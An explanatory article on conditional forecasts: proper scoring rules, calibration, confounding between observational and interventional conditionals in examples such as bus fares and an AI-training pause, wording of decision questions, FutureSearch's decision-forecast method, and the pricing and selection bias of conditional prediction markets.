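# Training and Checking Language Models on Conditional Forecasts: "If We Do X, Then Y"

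## What a conditional forecast is and how forecasts are scored

A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome, assuming something else happens first. People need such forecasts to choose between options. For example, a city council deciding whether to cut bus fares might hope that ridership will be up 10% a year later. A forecast that "ridership will be up 10% with probability 30%" does little to help the council decide.

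The 30% averages over both decisions. Suppose the forecaster thinks the council is as likely to cut fares as not. Then the 30% could come from a 55% chance of growth if fares fall and a 5% chance if they stay, or it could come from 30% either way. The cut would probably lead to growth in the first case, but in the second it would lose revenue without making growth any more likely. The average also changes when the forecaster's view of the council's decision changes. If a rumour persuades the forecaster that the cut is 80% likely, 55% and 5% average out to 45% (0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.05), although nobody has learned anything new about how passengers respond to prices. The council needs both numbers, 55% with the cut and 5% without it, so that it can weigh the fifty-point difference against what the cut would cost.

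### The terms

The condition, X, is the event or decision that the forecaster supposes will happen. The outcome, Y, is the event whose probability the council wants. Here X is the fare cut and Y is ridership being up 10% a year later. Because X is a decision somebody can take, a forecast of Y given X is a policy-conditional forecast.

The unconditional forecast, P(Y), is the probability of Y without assuming what the council decides. The observational conditional, P(Y|X), is the probability of Y given that X happens, for whatever reason. The interventional conditional, P(Y|do X), is the probability of Y if someone brings X about, with everything that led up to the decision left as it was. The observational and interventional conditionals can differ because the circumstances that lead a council to cut fares may also affect ridership. A decision maker wants the interventional one.

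The averaging in the bus example is an ordinary law of probability:

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) + P(not X) × P(Y|not X)

A question set that asks only for P(Y) and P(Y|X) compares a policy with a world that may still adopt it, so the difference between the two forecasts understates the gap between adopting the policy and not adopting it. In the bus example, the difference is 55% minus 30%, or 25 points. That is half the gap between cutting and not cutting, because the 30% baseline already includes an even chance of the cut. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), a paper on forecasting questions that no event will ever settle, describes this design and a fuller one that asks separately about the outcome with the policy and without it.

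### Scoring one forecast

A forecast can be scored only after its question resolves, that is, once someone can establish whether Y happened. A scoring rule then turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The two main rules are the Brier score and the log score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the Brier score to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a rule that forecasters could not game by misreporting their beliefs. It is the squared error (q − y)², where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gave a 30% chance that ridership would climb loses 0.49 if it climbs and 0.09 if it does not. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Under this rule, the same forecaster loses 1.20 if ridership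 climbs and 0.36 if it does not.

Both scores are losses here, so lower is better. Conventions vary, and a reader comparing published scores has to check them. Some authors flip the sign and call the scores rewards. Forecasting tournaments, contests in which people put probabilities on real events, often double the squared error, so a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25. Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, the two best-known public forecasting sites, use the Brier score and the log score respectively.

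The Brier and log scores are both proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they truly believe. Suppose a forecaster believes ridership will climb with probability 0.7. If she reports 0.7, she loses 0.09 with probability 0.7 and 0.49 with probability 0.3, which comes to 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21 on average. If she reports 0.9 to sound surer, she loses 0.01 with probability 0.7 and 0.81 with probability 0.3, or 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25. Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives the general formula. With true probability p and report q, the expected loss is

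p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p. For the log score, the expected loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope is zero where p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is also at q = p.

It is easy to pick a rule without this property. Absolute error, the plain distance between q and y, seems as reasonable as its square, yet a forecaster with a belief of 0.7 does best under it by claiming certainty:

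| Reported probability (belief: 0.7) | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

A model trained on absolute error would learn to answer 0 or 1 to everything. The problem is subtler with skill scores, which measure improvement over a reference forecast as a share of the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying scoring rule is proper. For the Brier score, though, the gain from reporting probabilities that differ from one's beliefs becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

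The Brier and log scores treat rare events very differently. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance loses 0.98 under the Brier score, and one who gave it 0.1% loses 0.998, which is hardly worse. Under the log score, they lose 4.6 and 6.9. Two proper rules can therefore rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that this disagreement can persist no matter how much data is collected. Whoever sets up the test has to decide which mistakes would harm the decision maker most.

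Proper scores are also training objectives. Minimising the average of a proper score over past cases, each with its condition and outcome, should make a model's probabilities approach the true distribution of Y given X, which is the observational conditional. With the log score, this is maximum likelihood estimation.

A proper score rewards honest probabilities on average, so it takes many questions to rank forecasters reliably. Aldous simulated tournaments of 100 questions. A forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 points beat a rival whose probabilities were off by 15 only about three times in four. With 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged from zero to 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate, and the very best never won. The best contestants gave nearly the same answers and got nearly the same score, while the scores of less accurate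 contestants varied more, and a few got lucky. The effect is probably milder in practice, because the simulated contestants made independent errors and real ones read the same news. Still, picking the top model out of many on a hundred resolved questions risks choosing a lucky model over a more accurate one, and a hundred resolved conditional questions are harder to collect because they resolve less often than plain ones.

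### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A forecaster is calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Calibration is easy to explain and check. A forecaster can be calibrated while knowing almost nothing about the case at hand, so calibration is only part of forecasting skill, though people often treat it as the whole.

Suppose half of a large group of cities like the one above cut fares, and the jump in ridership occurs in 55% of those cities and 5% of the others, or 30% overall. One forecaster says 30% for every city. Another says 55% for the cities that cut fares and 5% for the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has an average Brier loss of 0.21 and the second 0.1475, and only the second's forecasts would help a council choose. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, in general, the expected score equals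 miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Uncertainty is how hard the questions are (0.21 for both forecasters), and discrimination is how far the forecasts separate cases that turn out differently (0 for the first forecaster, 0.0625 for the second). According to Harvard Kennedy School (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments identified the highly accurate amateurs known as superforecasters, told a panel in June that good forecasting rests on calibration and resolution, which is another name for discrimination.

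Weather statisticians call a forecaster who always reports the long-run average "climatological". *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) compared one with an ideal forecaster in a simulation of 10,000 rounds. In each round the ideal forecaster knew the current state of the simulated atmosphere, and the climatological forecaster ignored it. Both passed the standard calibration check for such forecasts, which tests whether outcomes fall evenly across the predicted range. The paper proposes requiring calibration and then preferring the sharpest, or most concentrated, of the forecasts that meet it. Calibration alone is also not enough for policy questions, since a model can forecast 30% both with and without a fare cut, and be calibrated in both cases, without having learned how fares affect the outcome.

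### The world runs once

Scores and calibration checks need outcomes, but at most one branch of a conditional forecast ever happens. If the council cuts fares, everyone can see a year later whether ridership rose, but nobody can see what it would have been without the cut. If the council leaves fares alone, the forecast for the cut can't be graded. In either case, nobody can observe the difference between the branches, which is what the council cared about. Evaluators have partial remedies, such as grading only the branch that happens and reweighting the results, but the outcome of the other branch remains unobserved.

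Karger and his co-authors, including Barbara Mellers and Tetlock, who helped build the modern forecasting tournament, argue that this is why tournaments have stayed at the edge of policy debate. Officials with limited money and competing goals want to know what each policy would do. Tournaments mostly ask where trends are heading, such as how many people will die of COVID-19, partly because those questions can be resolved. Questions about a policy's causal effect rarely can be, so organisers can't score the answers for accuracy, and they need those scores to identify skilled forecasters and motivate them to work hard. Karger and colleagues call this the "rigor-relevance gap". To get around it, they have panels of proven forecasters predict one another's answers.

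The argument seems right about the incentives. Ideology can fill the gap, as it did in a survey that Tetlock (2015) described in *Edge Master Class 2015*. In the early 1990s he asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still exist if Ronald Reagan had never been president. Conservatives thought it probably would and liberals thought it probably would not, and their answers measured ideology as well as any other item on an ideology scale. Evidence on conditional forecasting is also limited. Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, favours having forecasters estimate each option's chance of success against a status quo baseline, but grants that the rigorous studies behind forecasting's reputation did not test this use of it.

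### A recent case: AI and biological risk

Experts still make such forecasts, because somebody has to decide. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to get better predictions out of people, published a study of whether large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, could help someone cause an epidemic. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The outcome Y was a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in the year 2028. They asked for its probability as things stood, and then under various conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

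| What the experts supposed | Probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

A legislator needs to compare the last two rows. If the drop from 1.25% to 0.4% reflects what the measures would do, they would cut annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, or at least 850 expected deaths a year, and the legislator can weigh that against the cost of screening. Most participants expected AI to reach the level in the virology row only after 2030, but the institute, working with the biosecurity group SecureBio, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. A reader who learns this can move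 from 0.3% towards 1.5% without asking the experts again.

It is much harder to tell whether the numbers are accurate. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, a forecast of 0.3% has a Brier loss of 0.000009 and a forecast of 1.5% has a loss of 0.000225, so both look nearly perfect. Only one of the two forecasts can be scored, because 2028 will happen either with the safeguards or without them.

One set of conditional forecasts could be scored on both branches because a randomised trial ran both at the same time on different people. In the trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, some with the internet alone and some with LLMs from mid-2025 as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters predicted the results beforehand.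 The forecasters' median prediction was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the LLM group would finish all three core tasks. The true figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the result. Their median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that, in a repeat of the trial with newer models, 25% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 5% of the others, the median rose to 0.7%.

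## Wording the question so that it asks what the decision would cause

A city council that asks how likely ridership growth is "if we cut fares" can get an accurate answer that misleads it. Suppose fuel prices may spike this year. Expensive fuel pushes drivers onto buses, and it also makes the council more willing to cut fares. Here is a new set of numbers for the bus example, in which growth (Y) again means ridership up 10% after a year:

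| Fuel prices | Probability | Probability that the city cuts fares | Probability of growth with the cut | Probability of growth without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spike | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| No spike | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The cut adds 10 points to the chance of growth in both rows. To see what a forecaster would report instead, multiply out the four ways the year can go:

| Case | Probability of the case | Probability of the case and growth |
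|---|---|---|
| Spike, cut | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.16 × 0.7 = 0.112 |
| No spike, cut | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.024 |
| Spike, no cut | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024 |
| No spike, no cut | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.72 × 0.2 = 0.144 |

The observational conditional takes the cases in the proportions in which they occur:

P(Y|X) = (0.112 + 0.024) / (0.16 + 0.08) = 0.57

P(Y|not X) = (0.024 + 0.144) / (0.04 + 0.72) = 0.22

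That is a gap of 35 points. The interventional conditional uses the same chances of growth, but cutting fares does nothing to fuel prices, so a spike keeps its probability of 0.2 whichever way the council votes:

P(Y|do X) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

P(Y|do not X) = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.28

The gap is now 10 points, which is the effect of the fare cut. The other 25 points come from fuel price spikes. Two thirds of the cuts happen during a spike, compared with 5% of the decisions to leave fares alone, and the probability of growth is 40 points higher during a spike whatever the council does.

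Statisticians call this confounding. A common cause of X and Y makes the association between them stronger or weaker than the effect of X on Y alone would. It can even produce an association when X has no effect on Y. The essay *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes seven equally likely states of the world before an American election. The winner never affects whether a hostile dictator launches a nuclear attack, and the chance of an attack is 2/7 whichever candidate is forced to win. But the dictator may fall from power, and the states in which he falls favour one candidate. As a result, the chance of an attack is 1/3 among the states where one candidate wins and 1/4 among the states where the other does. Voters who compared those two fractions would choose a president based on a difference that their choice does not cause.

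### A 62% chance of disaster

In 2026 FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, published an example in *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. A staff member played a senior policymaker deciding whether to back a legislative pause on training the most advanced AI models. He asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 for the probability that an event caused primarily by AI would do more than $1 billion in damage. Opus 5 gave 62% if the United States passed a pause before the end of 2026 and 8% if it did not.

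If those numbers are read as advice, they mean that a pause makes a catastrophe nearly eight times as likely. Opus 5's written reasoning was different. It put the chance of such a law at 1.5%, because the executive and the Republican Congress both opposed it and had only weeks left to change their minds. If the law passed anyway, Opus 5 reasoned, then "something snapped the political system hard enough" to force it through. That would most likely be a shock, and one that large may well involve a costly AI disaster.

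This is sound reasoning about P(Y|X). Someone who learned only that Congress had passed a pause should suspect that something terrible had happened. But the numbers are also consistent with a pause reducing the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of pauses follow a shock, and that 1.5% of the worlds without a pause have had a shock too. Suppose also that a pause lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 65% after a shock, and from 7% to 5% otherwise. The observational conditionals are then 62% with a pause and 8% without, exactly as Opus 5 gave them, yet imposing a pause would cut the risk from about 9% to about 7%. A policymaker who took the conditionals as the effect of a pause would mistake a helpful law for a dangerous one.

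Human forecasters do the same. In *forecasting the way i think about it*, a researcher at the Forecasting Research Institute writes that participants in the institute's studies took a policy's adoption as a sign of what kind of world they were in. The researcher finds this understandable but a problem for anyone who wants to know what the policy would do.

### Why models answer this way by default

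Language models learn mostly from records of a world in which people had reasons for what they did, so fare cuts appear in the text together with the problems that prompt them. Bai (2026) proves more generally, in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, that when an ideal predictor is fitted to observational data, the difference between its forecasts under two plans equals the true effect plus a confounding term. That term is guaranteed to be zero only if the information given to the predictor accounts for every common cause of the plan and the outcome.

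Bai then tested four models that forecast numerical series and accept planned future values of a control, such as a price schedule. He simulated a system in which a common cause drove both the control and the outcome, and a twin system in which the control moved at random. A model that correctly estimated the control's effect would give the same answer for both. With a true effect of 1 and the common cause hidden, the models' answers for the two systems differed by 0.57 to 0.95 on average. Bai next gave the models the common cause, including its future values, which would be enough for an ordinary regression to close the gap. One model's gap shrank by about 40%, and the other three shrank by roughly 10% or less. These are not language models, and the data were synthetic, but the result is a warning against assuming that a model will use a confounder properly once it is given one.

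When language models simulate shoppers, they can treat a stated price as a clue about other facts. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, gave GPT-4o mini 40 grocery products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the usual price, and asked it to fill in other details. When the stated price went up, so did the model's answers for the rival brand's price and the price the shopper had paid last time, although today's price can't change what a customer paid in the past. The simulated demand curve was an upside-down U, while the curve from a survey of about 1,000 Americans sloped downward as usual. Describing the shopper's demographics helped somewhat. Telling the model about the experiment, including how the price was varied, was the remedy that improved results in every model tested.

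### Six choices in wording the condition

A good question therefore has to make clear how X comes about. FutureSearch's "decision forecast" product is meant for cases where someone specific makes the decision and supplies the context, and where the decision comes soon and is hard to undo. Anyone who words a policy question has to settle these points, as well as which reactions count and what happens if the decider says no.

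The first thing to specify is who decides. If X is "the city cuts fares", the forecaster has to imagine the politics that would lead to a cut, and each imagined step is evidence about fuel prices, budgets and public anger. Naming a decider and a particular decision removes much of this guesswork, but some remains because a person's choice also reveals what that person believes. In *using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, a FutureSearch employee gives the example of a donor's gift, which is itself a sign that the project will succeed, since the donor would not have paid for a project that looked doomed.

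This problem goes away if the forecaster knows everything relevant that the council knows, because the vote then reveals nothing new. In the bus example, we only need to tell the forecaster whether fuel prices have spiked. The forecaster then answers 70% and 60%, or 30% and 20%, and the gap is 10 points either way. This works only for confounders that somebody has thought of, and adding detail causes problems of its own. Gui and Toubia found that when a prompt mentions rival products, simulated shoppers focus on them more than real shoppers do.

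The decision should also come soon after the forecast. If the council votes next week, little can happen before the vote. If it votes some time this year, fuel prices may spike in the meantime and affect both the vote and ridership, and a briefing given today can't cover that. Conditional prediction markets have the same weakness, called decision selection bias.

The question should also say how long each option stays in force, because a council that keeps fares as they are in March can still cut them in June. If the forecaster thinks there is an even chance of this, and that the later cut would work as well, the forecast effect of a March cut shrinks from 10 points to 5, and the council may conclude that fares hardly matter.

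Other people may also react to the decision. A rail company may match the lower fare, and the council may pay for the cut by running fewer buses. P(Y|do X) lets everything after the decision respond, so it describes a world that a council could bring about. *forecasting the way i think about it* rightly objects to asking forecasters to hold all else equal, because a world in which one policy changes and nothing else does can never occur, so nobody can score a forecast about it. The decider still has to choose which reactions to count. FutureSearch counts all of them by default, and notes that the answer for an anonymous donation leaves out the effect on the giver's reputation. Its *Forecast a Decision* guide for grantmakers has a sample set of assumptions that includes a public announcement and no other funder stepping in to replace a refused grant.

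The last choice, what "not X" means, gets the least attention and can change the sign of the answer. FutureSearch twice estimated how replacing Adobe's chief executive would affect its shares, after he had said he would leave once the company named a successor. *Fire the CEO* compared a new appointment with a search that dragged on for another year under the outgoing chief, and found that appointing an unnamed outsider added 4.4% to the value of a share a year out. *Dump the CEO, Thirty Years Later* compared removing him within three months, and finding a successor meanwhile, with letting the announced succession run on its own timetable. It found that replacing him lowered the median share price three years out by about 3%. The two pages would give a director opposite advice, though the horizon changed too, so the baseline is not the whole explanation.

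Put together, the council's question might read like this:

> The council votes next Tuesday. What is the probability that passengers make at least 10% more bus trips in the twelve months from 1 April than in the twelve months before, (a) if it votes to cut all fares by a fifth and keep them there for the year, and (b) if it votes to keep today's fares for the year? The attached memo gives current fuel prices, the budget and the council's reasons for considering a cut. Take into account how drivers, rail companies and the council would respond. Do not treat the vote as evidence about anything that happened before it.

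### FutureSearch's prompt and the evidence for it

FutureSearch produces decision forecasts by adding one paragraph to an ordinary forecasting request. It tells the model to imagine being in the room with the decision maker, who will choose soon and whom the forecast will influence. The model should forecast the outcome under each option as a separate hypothetical, count all later consequences, including other people's reactions, and assume the rest of the world responds realistically. According to FutureSearch's *Decision*, a page of its technical documentation, the model researches all the options together and reasons only from what a choice would cause, never from what it would reveal. The role is well chosen because an adviser in the room has the decision maker's information and speaks before the choice, and so would learn nothing new from it.

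The paragraph may not reliably change how a model reasons. FutureSearch says it designed the method from practice, not theory, and judges from the model's written reasoning that the method works about as well as a great human forecaster giving advice. It also published two checks using forecasts of 2029 earnings per share at eight large companies, with the chief executive either kept or replaced. In the first, it ran every forecast twice, and the gap between the two options changed by no more than 30 cents for seven companies. In the second, it asked for a plain forecast that didn't mention the decision, which should be close to the "keep" forecast. For four of the eight companies, the plain forecast was at least as far from "keep" as "replace" was. At Boeing, the median was $7.13 if the chief executive was kept, and $5.93 both if he was replaced and in the plain forecast. FutureSearch finds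 this comparison reassuring because the differences are small relative to the uncertainty in each forecast, but they are not small relative to the effects a board would be acting on.

Stable answers are useful, since a gap that changed with every run would be worthless, but they can't show that the gap is causal. Opus 5 might well give 62% and 8% every time even if the gap weren't causal.

The company's main application is grants. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 AI safety projects at three levels of funding, and the forecasts cost $57 in total. For ControlAI, a campaign group, it forecast the probability that 250 parliamentarians outside the United States would back the group's statements by the end of 2028. The probability rose from 39% with no grant to 70% with $1 million. FutureSearch then gave three of the projects to Claude Code, Anthropic's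 coding agent, with the same framing. Claude Code's probabilities with no grant were 4, 16 and 17 points higher than FutureSearch's. For the project with the 17-point difference, FutureSearch estimated that full funding would raise the probability by 16 points, which is less than that difference. The outcomes run to the end of 2028, so it is too early to tell which forecasts are better. FutureSearch points to its record on thousands of other questions, but that record is evidence that it can forecast what will happen, and a grantmaker needs to know how the outcome would differ between funding levels.

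FutureSearch's announcement omits the obvious test, which is to compare forecasts of the same confounded question with and without the added paragraph. FutureSearch also notes there that it did not fix the legislation example. That example breaks the company's own conditions because Congress is hardly a single decider, but confounding does the most harm in government decisions. The grantmakers' guide nonetheless recommends decision forecasts for any decision, including those made by a regulator or a government.

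A builder can easily check whether a forecaster treats a decision as an intervention or as evidence, without waiting for any outcome. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated users stayed the same people when an experimenter changed what happened to them. They asked about fixed traits, such as race, after each version of the experiment. The answers shifted in several major families of language models, although no experiment can change a participant's race. Epidemiologists call such a question a negative control. For the bus forecaster, the control is the probability that fuel prices had already spiked before the vote, under each option. A forecaster who treats the cut as an intervention gives 20% both times, while one who treats it as evidence gives 67% and 5%. Small differences can be sampling noise, and the check finds only the confounders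 that the control question is sensitive to. Lin and colleagues also found that adding traits relevant to the experiment to the users' descriptions reduced the bias, while adding less relevant ones sometimes made it worse.

### When the observational conditional is the right one

The 57% is the right probability of growth for a company that leases buses to the city but has no vote on fares. If the company learns that the council has cut fares, it should order buses based on that figure, because the cut affects ridership and is also evidence about fuel. An insurer that learns of a sudden pause on AI training should likewise move towards Opus 5's 62%. Somebody decided X in both cases, so the fact that X was a decision doesn't settle which probability to use. That depends on whether the person asking is choosing X, advising someone who is, or only watching.

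A good early-warning indicator need not cause the event it predicts, just as a falling barometer does not cause the storm. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had experts build branching sets of questions about near-term events, chosen to be as informative as possible about whether AI causes human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then gave conditional forecasts, which measure how much each answer would change their view. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average tree question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

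The observational conditional also suits causes that are already in the past. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* asks when the United States will lift a restriction on an AI model, first if officials had made an honest mistake and then if they had found a real risk of foreign access. Nobody can now choose the reason for the restriction, but the forecast dates differ between the two scenarios, and a customer planning around the ban can use the matching date once the reason comes out.

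## Conditional prediction markets and what their prices mean

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. If a contract on ridership growth trades at 30 cents, traders collectively put the chance of growth at about 30%, since anyone who thinks it is higher can expect to profit by buying. A conditional prediction market adds a condition to the contract, so its price is a natural benchmark for a model's conditional forecast. But the price is at best an observational conditional, and it can differ even more from what a decision maker needs when the decision depends on the price.

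### How a called-off bet works

In the previous section's example, the city council had a 24% chance of cutting fares, and the chance of ridership growth given a cut was 56.7%. A called-off bet on ridership growth should cost 56.7 cents. The buyer gets $1 if the council cuts fares and ridership grows, nothing if the council cuts fares and ridership doesn't grow, and the 56.7 cents back if the council leaves fares alone.

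A trader can build the same bet from two ordinary contracts. One pays $1 if the council cuts fares and ridership grows. That outcome has a probability of 0.136, so the contract costs 13.6 cents. The other costs 24 cents and pays $1 if the council cuts fares, whether or not ridership grows. The trader buys one "cut and growth" contract and sells 0.567 of a "cut" contract. The sale brings in 13.6 cents, so the position costs nothing to set up.

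| What happens | Profit on the called-off bet | Profit on the two ordinary contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut, ridership grows | +43.3¢ | +43.3¢ |
| Cut, ridership doesn't grow | −56.7¢ | −56.7¢ |
| No cut | 0 | 0 |

Two positions with identical profits should have the same price, or someone could buy the cheap one and sell the dear one for a certain gain. So the price q of the called-off bet has to satisfy q × P(X) = P(X and Y), which gives

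q = P(X and Y) / P(X) = P(Y|X)

So even if nobody has set up a conditional market, ordinary markets on "X" and "X and Y" imply a conditional forecast, which is the price of "X and Y" divided by the price of "X". This ratio is unreliable when X is unlikely. If "X and Y" trades at 1 cent and "X" at 2 cents, rounding to the nearest cent means the conditional probability could be anywhere between 20% and 100%.

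### From Hanson to Metaculus

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed using these prices to advise decisions in a 1999 article, "Decision Markets". His 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, give the example of a government considering whether to move troops, which compares the price of war if it moves them with the price of war if it doesn't. Other decisions in the slides include dismissing a chief executive, judged by the share price, and choosing a president, judged by GDP per head. Hanson later proposed futarchy, a form of government that uses such prices to choose policies. Voters and their representatives would settle on a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt whatever policies the prices indicated would raise it.

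Forecasting sites adopted conditional questions without having people bet money. Ought, a research organisation, ran an early series of paired questions on Metaculus because, as its *Conditional Series* puts it, every decision involves an implicit conditional forecast, though it granted that it is hard to tell where the causality comes from. In February 2023 Metaculus made such pairs a standard question type. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) asks whether Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be worth less than $1 trillion by 2025, first if Microsoft's Bing reached 5% of the search market and then if it didn't. Forecasters gave 56% and 44%. The 12-point gap may not be caused by Bing's success, since trouble at Google would both help Bing and hurt Alphabet. Metaculus allowed for this, telling question writers that a good pair might be one where a single factor drives both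 outcomes.

Metaculus scores only the branch that happens. In the example in the Metaculus FAQ, if it rains today, Metaculus annuls the forecast conditional on "no rain today" and scores the one conditional on "rain today" once its outcome is known. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023) ran from October 2023 to the end of 2024 and planned about 60 pairs, one a week. Sixty pairs require 120 forecasts and yield at most 60 scores, none of which measures the forecast gap between the branches. In one pair from the cup, *Will the GOP win these battleground states?*, 11 forecasters gave 84% if the condition held and 47% if it didn't. The condition held and the Republicans won the states, so the 84% forecast received a good score and the 47% forecast received none.

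The branch people care about often never happens. Another question in the cup asked about the chance of war between the United States and Iran if Ali Khamenei ceased to be Iran's leader in 2024. beza1e1's *Forecasting the Metaculus Conditional* reports that the community gave his departure a 13% chance. By that estimate, there was an 87% chance that the forecast of war given his departure would never be scored.

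### When the price makes the decision

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight argued that confounding remains even if the council promises to do whatever the market favours, as Hanson proposed. The promise seems to remove confounding because a fuel price spike could then push the council towards a fare cut only through the market.

Suppose you think a bent coin is equally likely to have a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads. A contract that pays $1 for heads is worth 40 cents to you. Now suppose that after you buy, someone will measure the coin's true bias, flip it only if it favours heads, and otherwise refund you. The contract is now worth 60 cents, because you are betting only on the 60% coin, even though you have learned nothing new about the coin. Finally, suppose that nobody measures the coin, and it is flipped only if the contract closes above 50 cents, with the same refund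 otherwise. Other traders know things you don't, so a high closing price is some evidence that the coin is good. The contract is therefore worth more than 40 cents to you, though Dynomight thinks probably less than ten cents more.

This can matter because better options may not get higher prices. Dynomight imagines markets on two coins, where the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the other market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and everyone knows it. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but a trader who wants to make money will pay more for B. If other people discover that B always lands heads, they will bid up its price, and the contract will pay $1. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price will collapse, and the trader will get a refund.

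Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't fix this, as long as everyone gets a refund when the market closes below some threshold. The payout can otherwise depend in any way on the price paid, the closing price and the outcome. Suppose two traders agree that the market has an even chance of closing above the threshold, and that the coin has a 60% chance of heads if it does. If it doesn't, one trader gives heads a 20% chance and the other gives it 50%. Overall, the first trader believes heads has a 40% chance and the second believes it has a 55% chance. But they disagree only about the case in which both get their money back, so they will pay the same price under any payout rule, and that price can't match both beliefs. The first version of the proof assumed only that the traders agreed on the average outcome above the threshold. A reader, Baram Sosis, pointed out that a payout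 could depend on more than the average, so Dynomight strengthened the assumption to full agreement about closing prices and outcomes above the threshold.

The theorem is about whether a single market's price equals a trader's overall belief. To choose well, the best option only needs to have the highest price. So8res, commenting on Dynomight's post, used this to defend markets in part. Suppose a cancer patient's doctors run a market on each possible treatment, including cutting off the left leg, which is the best treatment only if certain scans show a result that has a 1% chance. Traders can bid up the leg contract at almost no risk, because they will nearly always get their money back. But nobody should bid it into first place without believing in it, because the bid might cause the operation. On this view, the prices of unlikely options are untrustworthy, but the option with the highest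 price may still be the best one. Dynomight agreed that the last bidder has a reason to be honest, but worried that everyone would wait until the last second to bid.

### The coin market on Manifold

Bolton Bailey, a user of the play-money prediction site Manifold, turned the two-coin thought experiment into a real market, adding that traders would learn the true nature of coin B 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an issue of the site's newsletter, traders soon bid coin B up to 90%. Another user opened derivative markets on both coins, hoping to pull their prices together, but the gap remained.

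The newsletter granted that Dynomight had predicted the result, but objected that the set-up was contrived. Real traders almost never know the odds exactly, and real options have no scheduled time when hidden facts about them are revealed. That is a fair objection about how often the problem arises. The test still showed, more narrowly, that traders who all knew coin B had a 59% chance of heads priced it at 90 cents, and were right to do so.

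In another experiment, Manifold traders used conditional markets to choose their moves in a best-of-seven rock-paper-scissors match against a user called Tumbles, and won 4–3. Random play would win half of such matches, so this result is weak evidence that the method works.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the trick coin's price is badly biased and that acting on it would be a mistake. He says he has discussed this problem, which he calls decision selection bias, since 1999, and that it arises only when traders set a price, then information comes out, and then someone decides using that information. In Bailey's market, B's price was too high only until the secret came out, and by the close the prices ranked the two coins correctly.

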